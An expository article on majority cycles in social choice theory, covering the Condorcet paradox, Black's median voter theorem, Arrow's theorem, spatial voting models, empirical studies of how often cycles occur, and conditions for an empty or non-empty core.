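# Majority cycles, agenda control and the instability of collective choice

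## Majority preference and how it can run in a circle

When a group decides between two options by majority rule, the option with more support wins. With three or more options, majority preferences can run in a circle, as mathematicians have known since the eighteenth century. One majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and yet another C to A, so that whichever option the group picks, most of its members would rather have a different one. Such cycles are a subject of social choice theory, a field between economics, political science and philosophy that studies how the preferences of many people can yield a single decision. They matter in practice because the result of a vote may then depend on the order in which a parliament or committee takes its decisions, or on who drew up the list of options.

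### Rankings and head-to-head votes

The theory uses only each voter's ranking of the options from best to worst, not how strongly the voter feels about them. The theory also assumes that each ranking is consistent, so anyone who places x above y, and y above z, must place x above z as well. The list of every voter's ranking is called the preference profile, and it determines which option in each pair would win if only those two were on the ballot. If more voters rank x above y than y above x, then x beats y. The record of all these pairwise results is called the majority relation. For convenience, we assume an odd number of voters, none of them indifferent between any two options, so that ties never occur.

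A theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952 gives a good reason to build on choices between pairs of options. As Miller (2015) explains in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, simple majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, never counts added support against an option, and leaves a tie only where any single changed vote would break it. Problems that arise with three options are therefore hard to blame on the way the group decides each pair.

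A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option head to head. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician and philosopher whose *Essai* of 1785 began the subject. A Condorcet winner need not have the most first places, and with four or more options it need not be anybody's favourite. Condorcet illustrated the first point with 60 voters and three candidates. In the translation on the Mathematical Association of America's website, candidate A has the most first places but loses to B by 35 to 25 and to C by 37 to 23. C also beats B, by 41 to 19, and so is the Condorcet winner, although an election in which each person names one candidate would have chosen A. Schwartz, in *Cycles and Social Choice*, counts the finding that the candidate with the most first places may not be the Condorcet winner as the first of two discoveries in the *Essai*. The second is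 that a Condorcet winner may not exist.

### An example with four options

Three voters rank four options, a, b, c and d, as follows.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | a | d | b |
| Second | b | a | c |
| Third | c | b | d |
| Fourth | d | c | a |

Majority preference runs in a circle among a, b and d. Voters 1 and 2 prefer a to b, so a beats b. Voters 1 and 3 prefer b to d, so b beats d. Voters 2 and 3 prefer d to a, so d beats a. This is a majority cycle, and its possibility is known as the Condorcet paradox or the paradox of voting. Every voter in the example is consistent. The cycle arises because a different pair of voters decides each of the three votes, and no voter belongs to all three pairs.

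Adding c gives six head-to-head contests.

| Contest | Winner | Voters who prefer the winner |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | a | 1, 2 |
| a against c | a | 1, 2 |
| a against d | d | 2, 3 |
| b against c | b | 1, 2, 3 |
| b against d | b | 1, 3 |
| c against d | c | 1, 3 |

The win set of an option contains everything that beats it. Here the win sets are {d} for a, {a} for b, {a, b} for c, and {b, c} for d. None is empty, so there is no Condorcet winner. There is also a longer cycle through all four options: a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, and d beats a. Miller, who uses the same profile with other letters, points out that c is in the cycle even though all three voters prefer b to c. A group that starts at b and always follows a majority can move to a, then to d, then to c. After these three majority decisions, it has an option that every member likes less than b.

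The same cycle can arise among more than three voters if they form three factions, none of them a majority alone and any two of them a majority together. Ordinary preferences can also produce a cycle. In Miller's example, three people must share ten units of money, and each cares only about his or her own share. The division 4, 4, 2 beats 3, 3, 4 because the first two people gain. The division 2, 5, 3 then beats 4, 4, 2 with the support of the second and third. But the first and third people prefer 3, 3, 4 to 2, 5, 3, so the group returns to the first division. Kenneth Arrow thought he saw a cycle of this kind in the American Congress of the late 1940s, where the options were no federal aid to schools, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools. Miller regards the known cycles in recorded ballots as exceptional.

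### Why a single dimension prevents cycles

According to McLean and London, scholars had forgotten Condorcet's work by around 1820, and Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) later made the same discoveries independently, but readers neglected them again. The continuous history of the subject begins in the 1940s with Duncan Black, a Scottish economist who also discovered cycles independently and looked for conditions that would exclude them. Aldrich, in *Duncan Black*, describes him as trying to do for politics what Adam Smith had done for markets, using a schedule of preferences and a notion of equilibrium.

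Black's condition applies when the options lie along a line, such as a tax rate from low to high or a political spectrum from left to right. Each voter's favorite position is their ideal point. Preferences are single-peaked if, on either side of that point, the voter likes options less the farther away they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) illustrates this with three bears sharing a pot of porridge. Papa wants it as hot as possible, Mama wants it as cold as possible, and Baby likes it warm, with hot as the second choice. Their rankings differ, but all three are single-peaked on the line from cold to hot, and a majority prefers warm porridge to either alternative.

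Baby bear is the median voter, with as many ideal points on one side as on the other. Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, the median voter's ideal point beats every other option. If m is that point and x is any option to its left, the median voter prefers m to x. So does every voter whose ideal point is to the right of m, because m lies between x and their ideal point. Together these voters make up more than half of the total, so m beats x. The same argument in reverse shows that m beats any option to its right. If m is not among the options, the Condorcet winner is the available option that the median voter likes best.

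Single-peakedness also rules out cycles among the losing options. Suppose that x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so someone prefers x to y and y to z, and therefore ranks z last of the three. By the same reasoning, someone ranks x last and someone ranks y last. But one of the three options lies between the other two on the line, and a voter with single-peaked preferences never ranks that one last. Longer cycles are also impossible because, without ties, any longer cycle contains three options that form a cycle themselves.

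The four-option profile is special because no arrangement of a, b and d along a line fits all three voters' rankings. Among these options, voter 1 puts d last, voter 2 puts b last and voter 3 puts a last.

So voters need not agree on what is best, as long as they see the choice in the same terms. With an even number of voters, ties can spoil the group's ordering, although at least one option remains unbeaten. More seriously, Black's guarantee fails once options differ in more than one dimension, as Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) note in *Aggregation and Social Choice* before looking for a substitute.

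### Arrow's theorem

Black avoided majority cycles by restricting the rankings that voters may hold. Arrow asked whether some other rule could work without that restriction. His 1950 paper, *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, opens with the paradox of voting, using disarmament, cold war and hot war as the three options.

The modern form of the theorem covers rules that turn every possible profile of voters' rankings over three or more options into a group ranking, which may include ties. If such a rule ranks x above y whenever every voter does, and its ranking of any two options depends only on how the voters rank those two, then the rule has a dictator, a single voter whose strict preferences the group ranking follows in every profile.

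Schwartz objects that Arrow's theorem does not by itself imply that cycles exist, because Arrow required a fully consistent group ranking, which is a stronger requirement than the absence of cycles. Consider a rule that places x above y only when all voters agree, and declares a tie otherwise. It has no dictator, meets the other conditions and never produces a cycle, but it leaves most questions tied. Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko (2026), in *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox*, review a recent proof by D'Antoni that any rule that forbids ties and meets the remaining conditions will produce a cycle for some profile. Condorcet's difficulty therefore extends beyond majority voting to every such rule for combining pairwise comparisons.

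### Policies as points in a space

Many decisions involve more than one quantity, so political scientists often extend Black's line to a plane or a higher-dimensional space, in which each point is a complete policy. Every voter again has an ideal point. The simplest assumption is Euclidean preferences, under which a voter always favours the policy with the shorter straight-line distance to that point. The status quo is the policy that stays in force if the group adopts nothing else.

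Suppose a committee of three sets the changes to two budgets, one for schools and one for roads, in millions. The first voter's ideal point is (0,0), no change to either. The second voter's is (4,0), and the third voter's is (0,4). The status quo is (1,1). The table gives the distance from each voter's ideal point to the status quo and to three proposals.

| Policy | Voter at (0,0) | Voter at (4,0) | Voter at (0,4) |
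|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1), the status quo | 1.41 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| (1,0) | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.12 |
| (0,1) | 1.00 | 4.12 | 3.00 |
| (2,2) | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

Each proposal beats the status quo because it is closer to the ideal points of two of the three voters, a different pair each time. A circle centered on a voter's ideal point and passing through (1,1) encloses every policy that voter prefers to the status quo. The full win set is the region where at least two of the three circles overlap, which here is three petals that meet at (1,1). No policy lies inside all three circles, because (1,1) is within the triangle of ideal points and any move away from it takes policy farther from at least one of them.

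Taking the median on each budget separately can still give a point that loses a majority vote. The ideal points are 0, 4 and 0 on schools and 0, 0 and 4 on roads, so the median is 0 on both. But (1,1) beats (0,0) because it is closer to (4,0) and (0,4), the ideal points of two of the three voters.

### What "instability" can mean

The term "instability" covers at least three claims that need different evidence, though discussions of voting often move directly from cycles to instability.

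The most modest claim is that every option loses to at least one other in a majority vote. This depends only on the list of options and how the voters rank them, so anyone who has the rankings can check it before a vote, without knowing how the group intends to vote.

The outcome can also depend on procedure. A committee choosing among a, b and d from the four-option profile might hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option. If everyone votes sincerely, for whichever of the two options on the ballot they prefer, the option that enters last always wins. If a meets b first, a survives and then loses to d. If b meets d first, b survives and loses to a. If a meets d first, d survives and loses to b. If one of the options were a Condorcet winner, the order would make no difference, because such an option wins every head-to-head vote it enters. Even without a cycle,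 the outcome can depend on the voting rule, as when Condorcet's 60 voters elect A under one rule and C under another.

The list of options matters as much as the order. If d is dropped, a wins; if a is dropped, b wins; and if b is dropped, d wins. Black's theory begins only after the options have been chosen. The forum post *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948* reproduces a passage in which Black wrote, "We do not inquire into the genesis of the motions".

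The boldest claim about cycles is that they make decisions keep changing over time. For a cycle to have that effect, someone must be able to reopen the question, the rival option must reach a vote, and the majority that prefers it must turn up and vote for it. A committee that votes once and dissolves will never reverse its decision, whatever its members' rankings. A council may reverse itself every few years without a cycle, because its membership has changed or its members have changed their minds. Whether a policy lasts for decades or is reversed is therefore poor evidence of whether majority preferences contain a cycle. Schwartz, who thinks that writers have read too much into the spatial results, lists observed stability among what a theory of cycles still has to explain.

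## How often majority cycles occur

Researchers need voters' rankings of the options to measure how often majority cycles occur, but most elections and legislatures don't record them. Theorists therefore first calculated how often cycles would occur if voters ranked the options at random. Political scientists later collected real rankings from surveys and ballots and found far fewer cycles than random rankings would produce. Nearly all of those rankings are of parties and candidates, however, and there is much less evidence on bills and amendments.

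### Cycles among random rankings

The usual model, impartial culture, assumes that each voter picks a ranking independently and that every possible ranking is equally likely. Three options can be ranked in six ways, so three voters can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely profiles. Suppose that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Each majority needs at least two voters, so the three majorities need at least six pairwise preferences in total. A voter with a consistent ranking can hold at most two of the three preferences, so each voter must hold exactly two. The rankings that do so are abc, bca and cab, and each lacks a different one of the three preferences. If two voters shared a ranking, the preference it lacks would have at most one supporter, so each voter must have a different ranking. The three rankings can be assigned to the three voters in six ways, and the cycle in the opposite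 direction adds six more profiles, so 12 of the 216 profiles, or 5.6%, produce a cycle.

The chance of a cycle rises a little with more voters. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) credits the first calculation for a very large electorate to Guilbaud, in 1952. Under impartial culture, option a has an even chance of beating b and an even chance of beating c. The two margins have a correlation of 1/3, because a voter who ranks a above b has a two-in-three chance of also ranking a above c. In a large electorate the margins are close to normally distributed, so the chance that both are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or about 0.304. Each of the three options has that chance of being the Condorcet winner, so one exists with probability 0.912, and a cycle arises in the remaining 8.8% of cases.

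The chance that no Condorcet winner exists rises much faster with the number of options than with the number of voters. The table gives this chance under impartial culture, calculated from the probabilities that Harrison-Trainor collects.

| Options | 3 voters | 11 voters | Very many voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 16.0% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 22.9% | 25.1% |
| 6 | 20.2% | 28.8% | 31.5% |
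| 7 | 23.9% | 33.8% | 36.9% |

With ten options and very many voters, the chance that there is no Condorcet winner is 49%. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) gives a formula for any number of options and explains why the large-electorate limit is also a good approximation for smaller electorates with an odd number of voters. If the number of voters stays fixed as the number of options grows, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero. For three voters, Sauermann (2022) finds in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* that this chance shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of options, so quadrupling the options roughly halves it. It also becomes almost certain that the majority relation contains a cycle somewhere, though not necessarily at the top. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*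 (2025) applies this result to people's rankings of AI answers.

Impartial culture exaggerates the risk of cycles because it assumes that all the options are equally popular on average. If a million voters rank at random, the typical margin between two options is about a thousand votes, and chance alone decides which of them wins. Real contests are rarely so even. If just 50.5% of the population the voters are drawn from prefers a to b, a can expect to win by 10,000 votes, and random variation will almost never overturn that lead. In a large electorate, whether a cycle occurs therefore depends almost entirely on whether majority preferences in the underlying population are cyclical.

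If majority preference is cyclic in the population from which voters are drawn, adding voters makes a cycle more certain. Sauermann proves that a Condorcet winner is least likely when voters draw at random from the rotations of a single ranking, such as abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc, rather than from all possible rankings, as impartial culture assumes. An option can then beat all the others only if a majority of voters put it first. No calculation can establish which pattern real voters resemble, so *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule* (Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman, 2002) uses distributions modelled on surveys.

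### Surveys of national elections

Voters in most national elections mark one party or candidate, so their ballots do not show how they rank the rest. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, instead used the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, a series of post-election surveys whose respondents rate up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. They turned each person's ratings into a ranking, treating equal ratings as indifference and putting unrated parties at the bottom. Their data cover 424,413 respondents and 253 elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021.

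No cycle prevented a party from being the Condorcet winner in any of the 212 parliamentary elections. Such a cycle appeared in one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011, but it was fragile. About three-quarters of 10,000 new samples, drawn with replacement from the Peruvian respondents, had no cycle. When the respondents were weighted to correct for under-represented groups of voters, none of the samples had a cycle, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7% of them.

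Barbaro and Kurella also looked for cycles among parties that lose to a Condorcet winner. The 253 elections contain 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, and five of these sets were cyclical. The impartial culture model predicts about 710.

A close result does not necessarily make a cycle likely. In the German sample for 2013, the Christian Democrats beat the Social Democrats by only 799 to 772, and the Social Democrats were the Condorcet winner in about a quarter of the new samples. No cycle appeared in any of them, because both parties had a secure lead over the Greens. When majorities rank three options in a clear order, reversing the result between two adjacent options just produces another order. A single reversal creates a cycle only if the third option beats the first, and that contest is usually the least close of the three.

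The respondents' rankings fell far short of Black's condition if it is applied strictly, because in large samples almost every possible ranking turns up, including many that are not single-peaked. But people tended to rate parties lower the farther they were from their own position on the left–right scale, and seldom ranked the party in the middle last. In the Netherlands in 2017, fewer than 20% placed the liberal party D66 last among the three parties that won the most head-to-head contests, and about 80% had single-peaked rankings of the three. This tendency can prevent cycles even where politics has more than one dimension. Barbaro and Kurella's statistical analysis of the ratings pointed to three underlying dimensions in 49% of the elections and two in another 34%.

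Adrian Van Deemen's 2014 survey of the literature concluded that the practical importance of the paradox was still unsettled. Barbaro and Kurella attribute this largely to a lack of reliable data. They regard only two national elections in the earlier literature as likely cases, the American presidential election of 2016 and the Danish election of 1994. Their own surveys begin too late to test the Danish case, and they had to drop American presidential elections in which respondents had rated only two candidates. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found an early example of a cycle in a large electorate, using a poll that asked Danes to compare possible prime ministers in pairs.

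A study of 196 surveys from the same series seems at first to contradict Barbaro and Kurella. In a draft of *The Core of the Party System*, Desai and Kalandrakis (2022) ruled out a Condorcet winner in 113 of the surveys but not in the other 83. The published version, Kalandrakis and Desai (2025), puts the share of surveys with a Condorcet winner at 13.8%, or at most 42.3%.

The difference lies mainly in how the two studies treat indifference. Suppose that 40% of voters prefer party x to party y, 30% prefer y to x, and 30% rate them equally. Barbaro and Kurella count this as a win for x. Desai and Kalandrakis require more than half of all voters to prefer the winner, so by their standard neither party beats the other. The same survey answers can therefore make a party the Condorcet winner in the first study but only unbeaten in the second. Desai and Kalandrakis also tested for parties that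 no majority of all voters would replace with another party, and found at least one in every survey that might qualify. So their results point to widespread indifference between parties, with little sign of cycles.

### Ranked ballots and other collections

Some jurisdictions ask voters to rank the candidates, so researchers don't have to infer rankings from ratings. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, checked four large collections of ranked ballots for Condorcet winners.

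| Collection | Elections | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 536 (99.6%) |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) |
| Australian states and cities | 328 | 328 (100%) |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 (73.6%) |

A candidate with a majority of first choices is always the Condorcet winner, so one-sided elections raise the percentage of elections that have one. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, collected 182 American contests in which no candidate had such a majority. An earlier study had examined 147 of them and found only one without a Condorcet winner, so cycles are rare even in closer races.

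Both American exceptions were close. In a 2021 Minneapolis city council election, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had ranked those two the other way round, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In a 2022 Oakland school board election, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

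Margins this small also depend on how one reads incomplete ballots. Minneapolis voters may rank only three candidates, and five were running. Graham-Squire and McCune treat the candidates a voter leaves out as tied for last, but the voter may well have preferred some to others. Incomplete ballots are common. In Alaska's special election for Congress in August 2022, about 30% of voters ranked only one of the three main candidates.

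The online polls come from a free website where anyone can set up a vote, and more than a quarter of them have no Condorcet winner. The polls that have one average nine options and 33 ballots, far from the conditions of a national election. Some of the others may lack a winner because of ties, which are common when few people vote, so the share without a winner is an upper limit on the share with a cycle at the top. That limit is still much higher than in any of the political collections.

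Condorcet winners are rarer still in some data that do not come from people's votes. Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, gathered rankings from sources such as sports seasons and music charts, and drew 500 small elections from each source, with 15 options and 30 voters per election. Overall, 86% had a Condorcet winner, but only 37% of the elections drawn from a ranking of cities did. The "voters" in the city elections were twelve indicators of the quality of life, each of which ranked the cities differently. In another 28% of these elections, no city beat every other, but at least one had only wins and ties. In the remaining 35%, every city lost to at least one other, so there must have been a cycle.

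The city rankings have no common structure because each indicator measures something different. A committee could produce similar results if each member cared about a different aspect of the decision.

### Bills, amendments and options that never reach a vote

Legislation may be more like the city rankings than like a contest between parties. Voters choose among a handful of parties, each of which has already combined its positions into a programme. Legislators can recombine the provisions of a bill, which greatly increases the number of options, and a different majority may support each change. A low rate of cycles among parties is therefore weak evidence that cycles are rare in votes on a budget or a tax bill.

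Even for parties, the surveys cover only those that exist, so they can miss cycles that would appear if other parties entered. Desai and Kalandrakis illustrate this with five voters and four parties on a plane. One party beats each of the other three and is the Condorcet winner, yet a majority of the same voters would prefer a point on the plane where no party stands. If a fifth party moved there, it would beat the original winner but might lose to one of the other three, which would complete a cycle.

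Parliamentary procedure hides cycles in a similar way. When a legislature settles three options in two successive votes and the same option wins both, that option is the Condorcet winner, provided that everyone voted sincerely. If the option that enters last wins, the members have never voted between it and the option that lost first, and that vote would show whether there is a cycle. Researchers have to infer its result from speeches, party programmes or other votes. Where parties vote as blocs, an analyst can assign one ranking to each party and add up the seats on either side, but the conclusion depends on the accuracy of the assumed rankings.

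Most reported legislative cycles rest on reconstructions of what legislators wanted. Harrison-Trainor lists claims by Bjurulf and Niemi about the Swedish parliament and by Stensholt about a Norwegian parliamentary vote on an airport in October 1992, and a case from the American House of Representatives that William Riker described in 1958. Noël Vergunst identified a likely cycle in the Dutch parliament in 1995, over the nuclear power station at Borssele. Critics such as Donald Green, Ian Shapiro and Gerry Mackie object that many examples in this literature rely on speculation about legislators' preferences.

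These cases show at most that cycles can occur in parliaments. They cannot be used to estimate how often cycles occur, because scholars chose them on suspicion of a cycle, and nobody knows how many ordinary votes would look the same if studied as closely. The small number of cases does not prove that cycles are rare either, because most voting records lack the comparison needed to tell whether there was a cycle.

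Referendums could provide better evidence if voters compared every pair of options. Swiss voters do this when a popular initiative faces an official counter-proposal. They vote on each proposal against the status quo, then say which of the two they would prefer if both passed. The official count then contains all three majorities, so any cycle among them could be read directly from the results. Studies of referendums are few, however, and Barbaro and Kurella cite only two, one by Daniel Bochsler and the other by Mogens Justesen on Danish votes about European treaties.

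## The core and why it is usually empty in more than one dimension

Surveys and ballots can reveal a cycle only among the options that people ranked. When a policy can be any point in a space, it has infinitely many rivals, and every policy may lose to at least one of them. The core of majority rule is the set of policies that no majority would replace with another, which are the policies with empty win sets. On a line with an odd number of voters, the core is a single policy, the median voter's ideal point, by Black's theorem. With an even number, the core is the interval between the two middle ideal points.

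A core policy need not be a compromise or an average. Suppose three voters want to spend 0, 1 and 8 million on a bridge. The average is 3 million and the midpoint between the extremes is 4 million, but the core is 1 million, because two of the three voters oppose spending above 1 million and two oppose spending below it. If the third voter wanted 80 million, the average would rise to 27 million but the core would stay at 1 million.

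The core is also narrower than the set of Pareto-efficient policies, where any change that helps one voter hurts another. Every amount from 0 to 8 million is efficient. On a plane with Euclidean preferences, the efficient policies fill the smallest convex shape that contains all the ideal points, which for three voters is usually a triangle. These policies are the core if every change requires unanimity (Miller 2014, *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*), but under majority rule every one of them may lose to another policy.

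### Median lines

*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) uses median lines to explain why an unbeaten policy is so rare. A median line has no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side of it. If the number of voters is odd, there is exactly one median line in each direction. Fewer than half of the ideal points lie on either side of it, so it must pass through at least one.

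If a policy x is not on some median line M, it loses to y, the point on M closest to x. Everyone on y's side of the line parallel to M and halfway between x and y is closer to y and votes for it. That includes every voter on or beyond M, and they are a majority because fewer than half of all voters are on x's side of M. An unbeaten policy must therefore lie on every median line.

Conversely, suppose that every median line passes through x, and let y be any rival. One median line is perpendicular to the segment from x to y. The voters on that line and on the side away from y form a majority, and they are all closer to x than to y, so x beats y. With an odd number of voters, a core policy is therefore a Condorcet winner, and there can be only one.

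A core point x must also be some voter's ideal point. Infinitely many median lines run through x, and each must contain an ideal point. An ideal point away from x lies on at most one of these lines, so a finite number of ideal points cannot cover them all unless one is at x.

The budget committee with ideal points at (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4) fails this test. Each side of the triangle passes through two members' ideal points, with only the third member's off the line, so all three sides are median lines. No point lies on all three, so the core is empty. The proposals (1,0), (0,1) and (2,2), which beat the status quo of (1,1), are the closest points to it on the three sides. The average of the ideal points, about (1.33, 1.33), loses to (1.33, 0), which is closer to two of the members. Even (4,0), one member's ideal point, loses to (0,0). Every policy is off at least one side of the triangle,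 and a move to the nearest point on that side wins two votes.

### Plott's symmetry condition

In 1967 the economist Charles Plott described the conditions for a policy to be in the core when no two voters share an ideal point. If the number of voters is odd and their preferences are Euclidean, one voter's ideal point must be at the core policy. The other voters must form pairs whose ideal points lie in exactly opposite directions from that policy, though not necessarily at the same distance.

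The pairs are necessary because a line through the core policy must have equal numbers of the other voters on its two sides, except when it passes over some of them. As the line rotates about the core policy, a voter changes sides when one end sweeps over them. The numbers stay equal only if the other end sweeps over another voter, directly opposite the first, at the same moment.

Five voters satisfy the condition if their ideal points are (0,0), (10,0), (−10,0), (0,10) and (0,−10). Any alternative to (0,0) gets at most two votes. If the northern voter's ideal point moves from (0,10) to (2,10), the horizontal and vertical axes are still median lines, and they cross only at (0,0). But the line through the northern and southern voters no longer passes through (0,0). It has two voters on its left and one on its right, so it is also a median line. The three median lines have no common point,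 so the core is empty.

The proposal (1, −0.1) now beats (0,0) by three votes to two. It is much closer to the eastern voter and slightly closer to the northern voter, whose distance from policy falls from 10.20 to 10.15, and the southern voter, whose distance falls from 10 to 9.95. A smaller shift in the northern voter's ideal point would also leave the core empty, though the winning proposals would be closer to the centre.

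Plott's theorem assumes that at most one voter has the core policy as an ideal point, though some accounts treat his condition as necessary for any core. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, give a counterexample in which two of five voters share an ideal point and the ideal points of the other three surround it without any symmetry. The budget committee would fit this pattern if it gained two members who both liked the status quo of (1,1) best. Any change would move policy farther from the ideal point of at least one original member, who would join the two newcomers in voting against it. The core would survive small shifts in the original members' ideal points, but it would generally disappear if the newcomers' ideal points differed even slightly.

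Miller gives the more general condition, due to James Enelow and Melvin Hinich, that no line through the policy may have half or more of the voters' ideal points on one side. In some parliaments, it is reasonable to assume that members share ideal points. If a party with more than half the seats always votes as a bloc, its ideal point is the core, wherever the other parties stand.

### What "generically empty" means

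Saari (1997), in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*, informally explains that the core is generically empty when only contrived sets of preferences produce one and a slight change in those preferences can destroy it. The five voters arranged in a cross have one such contrived set. If an odd number of ideal points are drawn at random from a smooth distribution on a plane, the chance that they line up in exactly opposite pairs is zero. Banks, Duggan and Le Breton (2003) observe in *Social Choice and Electoral Competition in the General Spatial Model* that even if the population is perfectly symmetrical, a finite sample will not reproduce the symmetry exactly.

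Whether the core is usually empty depends on the number of dimensions and on whether the number of voters is odd or even. The table applies to simple majority rule with at least three voters, each with a different ideal point.

| Dimensions | Odd number of voters | Even number of voters |
|---|---|---|
| One | Always a core | Always a core |
| Two | Generically empty | Always a core with four voters, increasingly rare with more |
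| Three or more | Generically empty | Generically empty |

Even numbers of voters are different because a tie is enough to keep a policy in the core. If four voters' ideal points form a four-sided figure with no inward corners, the point where its diagonals cross is in the core. If one of the four points lies inside the triangle formed by the others, that point is in the core.

With six voters, one can have an ideal point at the centre of a regular pentagon and the other five can have theirs at its corners. Any line through the centre has at most three voters on either side, and replacing the central policy takes four votes, so the central policy is unbeaten. Small shifts in the six ideal points do not change this. The central policy ties with some of its rivals, however, so it is not a Condorcet winner. *How sensitive are the results in voting theory* (Bhattacharya and Ciardiello, 2024)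 shows that, under standard assumptions, a single core policy in the interior of the policy space is never a Condorcet winner when the number of voters is even.

Such arrangements soon become improbable as the number of voters grows. *The Probability of Majority Rule Instability in the 2D Euclidean Model* (Tovey, 2010) considers 2m voters drawn independently from any distribution on a plane that gives every line zero probability. For a core to exist, the two ends of a line rotating about the core policy must meet the other voters alternately. The paper uses this requirement to show that the chance of a core is at most 2 × m!/mᵐ, which is 44% for six voters, 19% for eight, 3% for twelve and less than 0.1% for twenty.

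Banks (1995), in *Singularity theory and core existence in the spatial model*, found errors in earlier proofs by Norman Schofield and Richard McKelvey about the exact number of dimensions at which the core generically disappears. Saari then showed that, when a change needs q of n votes and q is less than n, a voter's ideal point can remain in the core after small shifts in preferences only if the space has at most 2q − n dimensions. For a simple majority, this limit is one if n is odd and two if n is even. If q voters favour a policy, its opponents must win over 2q − n of them to reach q votes. Saari's informal explanation of the limit is that each defector needs a separate issue as an inducement.

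Although the core is usually empty in more than one dimension, the changes that win a majority may be small. In the five-voter example, the proposal that defeated the centre was only about one unit away, although a sequence of such votes can in principle lead almost anywhere.

An empty core also does not imply that voters will actually replace one option with another. Rubinstein (1980), in *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule*, notes that the core's definition ignores what might happen after the next vote. In the four-option profile from the first section, voters 2 and 3 prefer d to a. But b beats d, and voter 2 ranks b below a, so a cautious voter 2 may refuse to replace a with d. Rubinstein proves that, with finitely many options and strict rankings, at least one option is stable when voters reason this way. However, his solution can retain an option that everyone likes less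 than another.

### Requiring more than a simple majority

A group can also restore stability by making change harder. Saari's example is the election of popes. In 1179, after disputed elections had produced rival popes, the Third Lateran Council required a two-thirds majority. If a pope was elected by two-thirds of the cardinals, his opponents would have to persuade half of his supporters to switch to get a two-thirds majority for someone else.

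Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, found how large a majority a voting rule must require to guarantee that some policy is unbeaten. His theorem assumes that the set of policies is closed, bounded and convex, and that voters' preferences are continuous and convex. In d dimensions, a core exists for every such set of preferences if and only if a change needs more than d/(d+1) of the votes. That threshold is one-half on a line, two-thirds on a plane, three-quarters in three dimensions and ten-elevenths in ten.

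If voters have Euclidean preferences on a plane and changing policy requires more than two-thirds of them, the core is never empty. For each group large enough to force a change, take the smallest convex shape containing its members' ideal points. No move from inside that shape can please the whole group, so a policy that lies inside every group's shape is unbeaten. Each group leaves out fewer than a third of the voters, so any three groups share at least one voter, and their shapes share that voter's ideal point. By Helly's theorem, if every three of a finite collection of convex shapes on a plane have a point in common, then all of them do. The groups' shapes therefore all share a point, and that point is in the core.

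Exactly two-thirds is not enough because, in the budget committee, two of the three members can force a change and can always find one they both prefer. *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models* (Crès and Ünver, 2005) describes the same worst case in higher dimensions, with one voter at each corner of a tetrahedron or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

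Much smaller majorities suffice if voters are spread out more evenly. *On 64%-Majority Rule* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1988) shows that a 64% requirement eliminates cycles under restrictions on both individual preferences and their distribution across the population. In the Euclidean case, as Banks and colleagues state the result, the ideal points must form a continuous distribution with a log-concave density. A normal distribution or an even spread over a convex region qualifies, but two clusters separated by a gap do not. The result holds in any number of dimensions. In their 1991 theorem, Caplin and Nalebuff identify the mean voter's ideal point as an unbeaten policy.

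The largest possible majority against the mean is smaller when voters are spread evenly over the committee's triangle than when they are all at its corners. A line through the mean, parallel to one side, cuts off a smaller triangle containing four-ninths of the voters and leaves five-ninths, or 55.6%, on the other side. No other line through the mean has a larger share on one side, so no proposal can win more than 55.6% against the mean. For voters spread evenly over a convex region in d dimensions, the corresponding limit is 1 − (d/(d+1))ᵈ, which rises towards 63.2% as d increases.

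The required majority can be even smaller in particular cases. Miller examines two arrangements of 435 ideal points on a plane: a single cloud, and two polarised clusters resembling the parties in the American House of Representatives. In both, a core exists if a change needs 230 votes, or 53%, even though the polarised clusters do not meet Caplin and Nalebuff's conditions.

### The price of stability

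Supermajority rules favour whatever is already in force, so they violate the condition in May's theorem that the options be treated equally. Suppose nine voters have ideal points at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9 on a line. Under simple majority rule, only 5 is in the core. If a change needs seven votes, everything from 3 to 7 is in the core. A status quo of 3 then survives even though six of the nine voters prefer 4. If a change needs all nine votes, any policy from 1 to 9 survives.

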